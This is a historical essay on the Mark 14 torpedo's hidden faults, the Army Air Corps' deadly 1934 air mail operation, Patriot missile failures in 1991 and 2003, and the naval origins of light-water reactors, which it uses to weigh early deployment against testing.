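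The Navy hardly tested its torpedoes, mainly because they were expensive. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter plane without its engine, according to F. J. Milford, writing for the Naval Submarine League. The torpedo station at Newport therefore fired torpedoes with a liquid-filled practice head that made them float at the end of their run, so it could reuse them. In fleet practice, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging either. Because of secrecy, the fleet also received a dummy exploder that lacked the magnetic part, and selected officers began training on the real one only in the summer of 1941. Milford thinks the Navy probably fired more live torpedoes in December 1941 than in all its previous history.

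Captains soon reported that torpedoes were running too deep and passing under their targets. On 24 December 1941 the captain of USS Sargo fired 12 torpedoes, four of them from a perfect position, and all of them missed. The Bureau sent an expert to Pearl Harbor in January. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) quotes an officer who recalled that the expert examined his crew and could not point to a single fault in their work, but then blamed the crews for everything.

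Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken over the submarines based in Western Australia, decided to measure how deep the Mark 14 torpedo ran. On 20 June 1942 his men moored a fishing net in deep water near Albany. They loaded a practice head until it weighed as much as a warhead, set the torpedo to run at 10 feet and fired it from about 900 yards. It cut the net 25 feet down, according to HistoryNet. Over several shots, the average error was about 11 feet. By then, Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The Bureau criticised Lockwood's method, so he repeated the test and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet too deep.

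The torpedoes ran too deep for two reasons. First, the Bureau had made the warhead heavier over the years without making the practice head match it. Second, the torpedo's depth sensor measured water pressure, and the designers had put it at the tail, where water rushing past lowered the pressure. The sensor therefore registered too shallow a depth, and the torpedo steered down. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure, but the flow lowered the pressure at the recorder's position on the nose section by almost the same amount, so the check did not reveal the error. Testing the instruments on shore in a tank of still water would not have revealed it either, because both read correctly there.

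After crews began setting their torpedoes to run shallower, many exploded before reaching the target. The magnetic exploder reacted to changes in the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field near a steel hull. Close to the magnetic poles, where the field points steeply downward, the sharpest change comes almost directly beneath the keel, but nearer the equator it can come well before the torpedo reaches the keel. Newport had done most of its testing at a single magnetic latitude, far north of where the submarines were fighting.

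While torpedoes ran far too deep, they had seldom entered the strong part of a ship's field at all, so few people had noticed. Early explosions were also easy to misread, because through a periscope a blast 50 feet short of a ship looks like a hit. Seven of Tunny's ten torpedoes went off early in this way. Lockwood, who had moved to Pearl Harbor, collected reports from his captains and decoded Japanese messages that described the early explosions. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commanding the Pacific Fleet, ordered the magnetic feature switched off. (The Bureau's history puts this a month later, but Cox, Milford and *A New Perspective* all give June.)

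With the magnetic feature off, the torpedoes relied on the contact pin, which could fail on a square hit. In late July, USS Tinosa crippled a huge Japanese tanker with its first two salvoes, leaving it motionless. The captain, Dan Daspit, kept firing single torpedoes at it from good positions, and his crew heard them strike without exploding. Rowland and Boyd count 15 torpedoes fired and 12 hits claimed. Daspit took his last torpedo home for examination.

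Lockwood's men then dropped dummy-loaded warheads onto steel plates, and on 31 August they fired three live torpedoes at an underwater cliff off a Hawaiian island. Two exploded, and they hauled up the third and took it apart. The Bureau fired torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay and found the same fault. The firing pin slid at a right angle to the torpedo's path, and a hard blow bent its guides or jammed the pin against them. The mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots, but at the Mark 14's 46 knots the force of a square hit was nearly twice as great. Glancing hits were gentler and often worked, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. The workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter pin and the Bureau added a stronger spring. The torpedo was reliable by the autumn of 1943, and the Navy kept it in service until 1980.

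### How one fault hid the next

Some invented figures show why the crews met these faults one at a time. Suppose captains aim 100 torpedoes well enough to hit, but 80 run underneath the ship and a third of those that strike are duds. Only about 7 of the 87 failures are duds, so the crews have little reason to suspect the pin. After the depth is corrected, perhaps 10 torpedoes explode early and 90 strike, of which 30 are duds. The pin is no worse than before, but it now causes more than four times as many failures, and a reasonable officer might blame the repair.

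Two faults could also cancel out. A torpedo meant to strike a ship's side might run too deep and still do damage, because the magnetic sensor set it off under the keel. But early in 1942 the Bureau recommended setting magnetic torpedoes to pass 10 feet below the keel, which would have made sense if they had run at the depth set. Because of the hidden depth error, they passed 20 feet below, often too deep for the sensor to react.

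### Why the Bureau did not believe the crews

The Bureau had some reason for its confidence. As late as mid-1943, a report from the submarine command at Pearl Harbor listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. Captains using the same equipment in the same waters had hit rates ranging from under 10 percent to over 60 percent, which looked like a difference in skill. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* points out that the flaws were harder to trace because the torpedoes did sink ships.

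The figures were unreliable, however, partly because of how the Navy had treated the people who supplied them. Many captains asked permission to switch off the magnetic exploder and were refused. Some did it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Crews also made honest mistakes. They claimed to have sunk 211 ships in 1942, but Japanese records later showed 109, according to the Defense Media Network. They had fired 1,442 torpedoes, or about 13 for each ship sunk.

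Newport had also been judging its own work. Milford describes a station that had held a monopoly on torpedoes since 1923, was protected by New England politicians who wanted the jobs, and was cut off from most of American engineering. In 1938 half of the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned, and many surfaced with mud on their noses from the sea floor, 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance. In 1939 a visiting physicist found four causes of early explosions in about a week and reported that the engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder as a young officer, kept it switched on in his Australian command for months after Nimitz's order.

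This denial was probably not inevitable, although *Damn the torpedoes*, a history of the controversy, argues that it was, given such a complex and risky technology. The German navy did go to war with almost the same three faults, and its shore staff responded in much the same way. But people in the US Navy could keep a secret and still let outsiders check their work. Milford notes that in 1937 the Navy's own research laboratory told the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories everything it knew about radar, another secret project.

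### Early use or better tests

The two histories support early exposure, although some of the contrast between them has other causes. The Navy discovered its carriers' weaknesses in mock battles and its torpedo's in a real war, where they did far more harm. But carrier failures were also easier to see, because a crash on a flight deck happens in front of the whole crew, while a torpedo fails underwater. Nor was an early start enough by itself. Britain had its first flat-topped carrier in 1918, four years before Langley, and still did less well with carriers than the Americans. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (Van Tol, 1997) attributes this to a mixture of technology, operations and organisation.

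The Fleet Problems that helped the carriers were also operational testing rather than early deployment in the strict sense, because the attacks in them, including those on the Panama Canal, were simulated. Langley comes closer to early deployment, since it was a cheap ship in regular service and crews worked out their routines on it before the expensive carriers arrived. Even so, it saw no combat between the wars.

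The Mark 10, an older torpedo, entered service in 1915, and submarines carried it for more than 25 years before the Bureau told crews, in January 1942, that it ran four feet too deep. The Navy had deployed it early by any ordinary definition, but didn't discover the fault in those years because crews hardly ever fired one in a way that could reveal it.

Combat revealed the faults that Newport had missed, and submarine crews found them first because they fired the most torpedoes. Destroyers carried a related torpedo with the same exploder, and Cox says their crews took longer to notice its problems because they had fewer chances to fire it. This is learning by doing, much as Gans's model describes it. But crews could mostly tell from combat only that something was wrong. Simple trials with nets, steel plates and a cliff then identified the faults. A trial can examine each part separately,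 so a tester with a net and a steel plate could have found the depth error and the weak pin in the same week, in either order.

Combat could mislead people as well. At the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, airmen mistook many near misses by bombs for torpedo hits, and commanders became overconfident in their torpedo planes. A month later, at Midway, the Japanese shot down nearly all the torpedo bombers, which had scored no hits. Later tests found 12 major flaws in the air-dropped torpedo. Pilots had been required to fly low and slow to protect it, but the tests showed that this made the damage worse because the torpedo struck the water too flat.

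The Navy could have afforded adequate tests. Twenty live shots would have used up about $200,000 worth of torpedoes, less than a tenth of one percent of its annual budget in the 1920s. The depth error affected nearly every torpedo, so two or three shots through a net would have revealed it. If a third of square hits failed, 20 such hits would almost certainly have included a dud. The tests would have been less certain to reveal early explosions. Submariners thought that about 10 percent of their torpedoes went off early, which would give 20 shots an 88 percent chance of producing at least one early explosion. At the Bureau's estimate of 2 percent, the chance is only 33 percent. All 20 shots might also have gone well at Newport without showing how the torpedoes would perform in the Pacific. The 800 torpedoes that crews fired in combat before the net test cost about $8 million, and firing them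 put the crews in danger.

Rowland and Boyd suggest a cheaper remedy that is closer to early deployment. If the Bureau had given the fleet the magnetic exploder years earlier, routine practice shots, which passed under their targets anyway, would have tested it many times with ordinary crews and in different waters. Those shots would still have been practice rather than real use, because the United States was at peace for almost all of those years and its submarines had no enemy ships to fire at. A torpedo also has no minor everyday use in which it can fail harmlessly. Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, drew a similar conclusion in 1943, when he ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device as standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

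## The Army Air Corps and the air mail in 1934

The Army Air Corps, the forerunner of the US Air Force, discovered how badly it flew at night and in cloud while carrying civilian mail, rather than in exercises like the Navy's Fleet Problems. In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt gave it ten days to take over the country's air mail from the airlines. Twelve airmen died before the airlines took the mail back that spring. Some writers credit the episode with reforms that helped prepare the Air Corps for the Second World War.

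### Ten days' notice

Airlines had carried the mail under contract since the 1920s. A Senate investigation accused the previous administration of unfairly dividing the routes among three big holding companies, and on 9 February Roosevelt decided to cancel the contracts. (In 1941 a federal court found that there had been no fraud.) Postmaster General James Farley wanted the cancellation to take effect on 1 June, which would have left time for new bids. Roosevelt refused because the airlines would have kept profiting until then.

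That same morning a postal official called in Major General Benjamin Foulois, the head of the Air Corps, and asked whether his men could fly the mail. According to *Foulois and the U.S. Army Air Corps, 1931-1935* (Shiner, 1983), an official Air Force history, Foulois studied the routes for almost three hours, said yes, and added he could be ready "in about a week or ten days". He did not realise that the official meant ten days from that moment. Roosevelt signed the order before Foulois had told his superiors about the meeting, and service was to begin on 19 February.

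Foulois agreed partly for a reason that resembles the argument for early deployment. He believed the Air Corps had to be ready for war at any time, so he welcomed a hard test in peacetime. He also hoped the publicity would bring in money. But he did not check whether his pilots had the skills for the job.

### What the Air Corps lacked

A pilot in cloud or darkness cannot see the horizon and needs instruments to tell whether the plane is level and where it is heading. The Air Corps owned 460 artificial horizons and 274 directional gyros, which do these two jobs, but it was saving most of them for future aircraft. Mechanics now installed them in a hurry, sometimes with baling wire, and often on solid panels where engine vibration soon disabled them. The Corps' radios had a range of about 30 miles, roughly a third of the range of the airlines' radios.

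Of the about 262 pilots who flew the mail, only 31 had more than 50 hours of night flying, and only two had more than 50 hours on instruments. Foulois told a House committee that he had assigned his most experienced men. But he had kept the flying schools running, so many of the best pilots stayed there as instructors, and second lieutenants flew most of the mail runs.

The planes were also wrong for the work. Most had open cockpits, and the winter was one of the worst in years. An airline's mail plane carried close to a ton. The P-12 fighter carried 50 pounds of mail, which made it tail-heavy, and the Corps withdrew it from the routes after a week, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008).

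Many people knew about these weaknesses beforehand. In September 1933, seven Army planes ran into fog over New York at night. Only two returned to their own field, and three of the crews bailed out. A few days before the mail service began, Commerce Department officials told the Washington Post that the Army might never match the airlines, because its pilots lacked instruments and practice in using them. The humorist Will Rogers predicted in his column that some of the pilots would die.

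### The crashes and the death counts

The first three men died on 16 February on practice flights in snow and fog. A blizzard hit the East on the opening day, and by 23 February three more men were dead. Four more died in three crashes on 9 March. Roosevelt summoned Foulois the next day and asked him when the killing would stop. Foulois recalled answering that it would stop only when airplanes stopped flying. Foulois then suspended the service for eight days, during which an eleventh man died on a training flight. A twelfth died after flights resumed on 19 March. The airlines began taking back the routes in early May, and the Army flew its last mail on 1 June.

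Shiner counts 12 deaths and 66 crashes. Cook (2018), in *Flying Blind*, says "nearly a dozen" deaths, and some accounts give 13. The totals probably differ because writers disagree about which practice and ferry flights to count as part of the operation. Only one of the first six men to die was on a scheduled mail run, and by the narrowest count only five of the dead were on planes carrying mail. The Corps completed 65.8 percent of its scheduled flights.

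Foulois insisted that flying the mail was no more dangerous than ordinary Army flying, and the yearly figures seem to support him. The Air Corps lost 46 people in flying accidents in 1933, 54 in 1934 and 47 in 1935. The public hardly noticed the airliner crashes that happened while the Army was flying the mail, which killed eight people near Salt Lake City in February and four more in March.

The death rate looks worse when measured by flying hours. Army pilots flew the mail for about 13,000 hours, so even the narrow count of five deaths is one per 2,600 hours. If the Corps' roughly 1,300 regular officers each flew about 200 hours a year, its 46 deaths in 1933 were one per 5,700 hours. On this rough estimate, carrying the mail was at least twice as dangerous as normal duty, even without counting the men who died preparing for it.

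### Which faults the Corps could fix

Unlike the Navy's torpedo crews, the mail pilots could tell what was wrong within days. Another official history, *Aviation in the U.S. Army, 1919-1939* (Maurer, 1987), follows several of their complaints through the supply system. On 16 February pilots reported that glare from the engine exhaust blinded them at night. Metal rings that collected the exhaust would solve this, but on 9 March the Corps' supply branch was still promising to order them for delivery a month later. Pilots also asked for thermometers to know when ice might form on the wings. The supply branch said buying them would take two months, and the pilots went back to work without them.

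Foulois could issue orders faster than he could supply equipment, and he repeatedly told his commanders to put safety ahead of the mail. Many pilots flew in bad weather anyway. Newspapers were calling them incompetent, and they wanted to prove otherwise. Some also believed the mail had to get through whatever the weather, though commercial pilots routinely turned back. At Cleveland, an officer cleared Second Lieutenant Charles Hollstein to take off at two in the morning with a faulty radio and bad weather ahead. Hollstein had earned his wings less than seven months before. He crashed near Uniontown, Pennsylvania, walked into town to report it, and then went back to the wreck for the mail sacks.

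The suspension in March worked better than the orders had. Mechanics moved the instruments to panels that absorbed vibration, and Foulois cut night trips from 38 a day to 14 and gave them to his most experienced pilots. Only one more man died. Shiner gives some of the credit to the extra training and stricter rules. But spring was coming, and the Corps was now flying only about 40 percent of the airlines' old mileage, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning.

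### What changed afterwards

The Secretary of War responded to the crashes by appointing a committee under Newton Baker, who had held the same office during the First World War. The Baker Board was the fifteenth body in 16 years to examine the Army's air arm. It heard 105 witnesses and reported in July 1934. The Army's General Staff, which wanted to keep control of aviation, managed the inquiry closely. One of its officers led the questioning, and Foulois was the only airman among the five generals on the board. The report largely repeated the conclusions of a 1933 Army board on organisation and on the number of planes the Army needed.

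Instrument training is the reform most clearly connected with the air mail. Before 1934 a pilot in a combat unit might fly as little as five hours a year on instruments. In April 1935 Foulois raised the requirement to between 20 and 30 hours and increased night flying. He had already added 35 hours of instrument and navigation work for every student pilot. New planes now came with two-way radios. In June 1934 the Air Corps bought its first Link trainers, mock cockpits for practising instrument flying on the ground. The timing suggests the crashes prompted the order.

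Before the crashes, the Corps had issued its first directive on instrument training, in 1933, and opened two small navigation schools that October. When the mail operation began, 38 officers had finished the course and another 41 were halfway through it. The schools then closed so that their instructors could teach the mail pilots. The crashes seem to have led the Corps to make such training a general requirement.

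The connection is weaker for the General Headquarters Air Force, created in March 1935, which put combat aircraft under one commander instead of dividing them among the Army's regional commands. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Valor* (1995) calls the air mail operation the first step in a chain of events that led to an independent Air Force. Shiner's chronology suggests that the process began earlier. The Army had accepted the idea of such a force in 1923, and the General Staff agreed to create it in the autumn of 1933. One of its generals told the Baker Board that the force would already exist if the air mail and some bills in Congress had not delayed it, so the episode may have held back the reform. But Shiner thinks there would have been no Baker Board without the air mail, and he doubts that the War Department would have made many of the smaller improvements on its own.

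The crashes did even less to increase the supply of aircraft. Congress gave the Air Corps no more money for the next fiscal year than it had for the last. Roosevelt stopped holding back the Corps' funds and asked for more from fiscal 1936 on. But the Baker Board had endorsed a force of 2,320 planes, and the government did not pay for that many until the eve of the Second World War. In October 1935 the new combat force had 346 planes, fewer than half of them standard combat types. The Martin bomber that made the old open-cockpit biplanes look obsolete was already arriving when the mail operation began, so the crashes cannot explain its adoption.

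### Low stakes for whom

The operation met the conditions of detection and reversibility unusually well. Crashes made the front pages, so nobody could deny them the way the Bureau of Ordnance denied the torpedo's faults. The airlines still had their planes and most of their pilots, and could take the routes back within weeks. The operation met the condition of resemblance only partly. Army crews would also have to find their way at night and through cloud in a war, but the mail routes had lighted beacons and radio beams to guide them. As one group commander pointed out, no beams or lights would show a pilot where the enemy was. The Air Corps corrected problems quickly when Foulois could order the change himself, but slowly when the change took money.

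The stakes were low for the country, since a failed flight usually meant a late letter, and Farley boasted that the Army had not lost a single pound of mail. But the pilots risked their lives. More than half of them had under two years' flying experience, and many were reserve officers serving for a year. Some enlisted men in the ground crews earned $21 a month, and Congress did not approve their allowance of $5 a day for living away from base until 27 March, so they slept in hangars and borrowed money for food. After the first deaths, a woman in California telephoned Captain Ira Eaker, who ran one of the western routes, and called him a "bloody butcher", according to American Heritage.

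The people who stood to gain were not the ones at risk, a problem Short warned of in reviewing Wildavsky. Roosevelt wanted to punish the airlines and Foulois wanted to test his force, but the pilots would be the ones flying through blizzards in open cockpits. They had chosen a dangerous profession, and many were eager to go, but Foulois had assured everyone that the work was no more dangerous than usual without checking. The Corps could also have measured its pilots' weakness at instrument flying with far less risk by having them fly under a hood in daylight with an instructor on board, as its own schools were doing.

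Averaging the risk over the whole country would make almost any trial look safe, so anyone who calls a trial low-stakes should say who will be hurt if it goes wrong and whether those people know the odds.

### What a rushed adoption taught

The Air Corps took on the air mail in a rush, in an emergency that Roosevelt had created, and still came out of it better at flying in bad weather. This counts against the claim that people learn only from gradual adoption, although the Air Corps had unusual freedom to stop and fix problems. Foulois could ground every plane for eight days while mechanics moved the instruments, which no commander could do in the middle of a war.

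Gradual adoption had already produced most of the knowledge the Corps needed, though pilots had died in that process too. Of the first 40 pilots the Post Office hired to fly the mail, 12 died in 1919 and 1920, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 1922 the service could go a whole year without a fatal crash, and it later made night flying routine with instruments, beacons and lighted emergency fields. The airlines inherited these methods. The Air Corps took over their routes in ten days without learning how the airlines flew them, and did not call up any of the airline pilots who had lost their jobs until 8 March. Waiting until June, as Farley wanted, would have given the Corps better weather and almost four months to learn the airlines' methods and call up their pilots.

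A more gradual start might also have led to less change. The Corps could already have known most of what the crashes revealed about its pilots, but after them it could no longer put off the problem. The flight that got lost over New York in September 1933 was the kind of early, low-stakes failure that advocates of gradual adoption hope for. The Corps opened its two small schools a month later, but for most pilots the requirement stayed at five or ten hours a year until after the air mail deaths.

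## The Patriot missile: faults seen early and not corrected in time

The Air Corps had at least one clear warning before the air mail crashes and did little about it. The US Army had far more warning about the faults of Patriot, its main air defence missile. In 1991 an ally measured one fault two weeks before it led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers. Army trials and exercises revealed others before Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The makers of the Mark 14 torpedo had hardly looked for its faults, whereas Patriot's were found but not fixed in time.

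### How Patriot decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station in a van and usually eight launchers. Its computer uses an object's speed, height and path to classify it as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The Army introduced Patriot in 1984, mainly to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who began studying the system in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Early studies found that its software handled ambiguous situations badly, and the Army at first told crews not to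 use the automatic mode. But when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because the missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

### The clock at Dhahran

Patriot's computer kept time by counting the tenths of a second since the crew last switched it on. To predict where a missile would be next, it had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer could hold each number to only 24 binary digits. The figures in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, imply that the computer lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth it counted.

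The error mattered because of how the radar followed a target. After spotting a possible Scud, the computer calculated a small area of sky, called the range gate, where the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. If the time was wrong, the gate was in the wrong place. After 100 hours the sum is:

100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds

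0.3433 seconds × 2,000 metres per second = 687 metres

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

(GAO's table implies a speed of 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres.) Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which took about 20 hours.

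The fault would hardly have mattered in the job Patriot was designed for. The designers expected a battery to run for a few hours before moving, and to face aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour. After four hours, the gate for such an aircraft would have been off by about 10 metres, so the Army could have used Patriot that way for decades without noticing the fault.

On 11 February 1991 the Army office that managed Patriot, in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing the 20 percent shift after eight hours. American commanders had no such data, because they had refused to attach recorders to their own batteries for fear of causing a shutdown. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough to lose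 a target, and they never used the Israeli data to work out the limit, although a 20 percent shift after 8 hours implies a 50 percent shift after 20 hours.

By 25 February, Alpha Battery, which guarded the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours, so its last restart was no later than about the day of that message. The battery did not fire at an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks. Besides killing 28 people, the Scud wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

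The crew could have managed without the new software by restarting the computer every eight hours. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so this would have kept the shift to 20 percent and taken the battery off watch for less than five minutes a day. But the officials who understood the fault did not know how crews were using the battery, and the crew did not know that running time mattered. In *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, Jeffrey Ding blames this gap between soldiers and the engineers who wrote their software. Huntsville had needed only five days to turn the Israeli data into a repair, but what it learned did not reach the crews as quickly.

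### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, by Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004), describes several things that had gone wrong at once. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which answers a coded radio signal, had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition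 aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change. But the Army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system. The inquiry put the time they had to decide at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army review, puts it at less than ten seconds.

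After this, some commanders put their launchers on standby so that they could check again before firing. In early April this precaution contributed to another death. Patriot radars working close together produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor hit the plane and killed the pilot.

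Between these two losses, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed it without hurting anyone. Ding includes this incident and counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. Hawley counts only shots by US Patriot crews and gets two in 11.

### Why trusting the system was dangerous

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack and not the war that took place. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. The two mistaken shootings amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but they made up 18 percent of US engagements because there were so few real targets. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and the crews had engaged them all, two mistakes would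 have been 0.2 percent, so whether crews should trust the software could depend on how many missiles the enemy fires.

Operators were supposed to catch the errors. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen for hours while nothing happens and then overruling a machine in seconds, especially if the machine has nearly always been right. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

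Success in 1991 had made this worse. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft while using the automatic mode in that war, but the Army was proud of Patriot and came to rely on the mode. It then cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this, but it had no effect. By his own account, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the way the Army had taught crews to trust the system.

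### Faults that nobody had to fix

Many people knew about parts of the problem before 2003. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software could mistake aircraft for missiles. Pilots disliked flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted form of IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. Only one of the main faults, the false tracks from neighbouring radars, seems to have been hard to foresee.

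Much of this knowledge never got from the engineers to the trainers. According to Hawley's 2007 review, software upgrades only partly fixed the misclassification testers had found, and the Army did not add a warning about it to training or procedures. Developers assumed operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. When operators did badly in a test, officials tended to call it a training problem and leave it for later.

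The Army rarely made the fixes it had put off, and its rules help to explain why. If a test exposed a fault in equipment, the programme manager had to produce a repair plan before the Army would release the equipment, and an independent evaluator followed the plan's progress. If the fault was in training, the evaluator could tell the commands responsible for training but could not require a plan from them. Hawley describes this arrangement from a test in 2006. It probably applied to the earlier tests too, which would explain how a fault could appear in one trial after another without anyone being responsible for fixing it.

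The design was also hard to change. The Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, decided what the system should do, built it, and let soldiers try it only near the end, when changes were expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army gave the panel to soldiers anyway because it had already paid for it.

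The clock error was much easier to correct, because it was in one piece of software that one office controlled. To prevent the Tornado's loss, several organisations would have had to act: Raytheon on the software, the Army on training, the air planners on flight routes, and the British on the aircraft's IFF. Each could reasonably have thought that another safeguard would work.

### How far Patriot improved

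Patriot improved, and use in war prompted many of the changes. The Army modified its software six times during the 1991 conflict and later ran an endurance test to find other faults that grew with running time. In 2003 crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. A new interceptor accounted for only two of the nine, according to the Arms Control Association, so most of the successes came from improved versions of the older one.

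The improvement is hard to measure, though. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), pointed out that Iraq had fired missiles that were slower than Scuds and easier to hit, and that Patriot could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Scuds had. The 1991 baseline is also uncertain. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute between the Army and two MIT scientists over how well Patriot had done that year.

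After 2003 the Army also changed how crews decide to fire. Hawley described one new feature, Weapon Safe, in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). When it is on, an operator has to consent to each engagement, so crews no longer need to put launchers on standby. Trainees now practise with incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepts that the system can be wrong.

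The training itself changed less. In the 2006 test of software meant to fix the faults of 2003, crews again "shot down" friendly aircraft, and the request to release the software mostly left out their difficulties. Several years later, the Pentagon's testing director said that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. As late as 2017, Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

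The quickest remedy was to restrict firing without changing the design. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This could have been disastrous if Iraq had fired more ballistic missiles, since crews often have no time to ask, but Iraq fired no more. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. They protect friendly aircraft whether or not the software and training have improved, so a good safety record under them would be weak evidence that the Army has fixed the underlying faults.

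## Light-water reactors: a naval choice that became the civilian standard

The Army could correct Patriot's clock in a few days once it knew what was wrong. A nuclear power station is much harder to change, because it runs for decades and an industry of suppliers and trained staff grows up around its design. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other types use gas, liquid metal or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines around 1950, before anyone had built a power station with it. Critics of early deployment often cite light water's dominance as a case of early use locking in a design.

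### From submarines to power stations

Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine and run for months without shipyard maintenance. He backed two designs. Westinghouse built a pressurised water reactor, which keeps the water around the fuel at such high pressure that it cannot boil, and uses that water's heat to make steam in a separate loop. General Electric built a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which carries heat very well but reacts violently with water. USS Nautilus went to sea with the Westinghouse reactor in January 1955. The sodium system in a second submarine, USS Seawolf, developed leaks, and the Navy replaced it with a pressurised water reactor within a few years.

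Rickover also built the country's first full-scale civilian plant. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had him turn the design into a power station. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957 and produced 60 megawatts of electricity. The AEC wanted a working plant quickly, partly to show that the United States led in peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the naval design was ready.

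Utilities held back at first because nuclear plants were expensive. Then in 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed price of $66 million. The plant had a boiling water reactor, a light-water type in which the water turns to steam inside the reactor. General Electric expected to lose money but hoped to stimulate the market, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Westinghouse made similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts, but orders for nuclear plants rose from four in 1965 to 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear power made up almost half of the capacity utilities ordered.

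Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the Navy's early adoption of them. Many people considered the design inferior, but it was already entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the civilian market.

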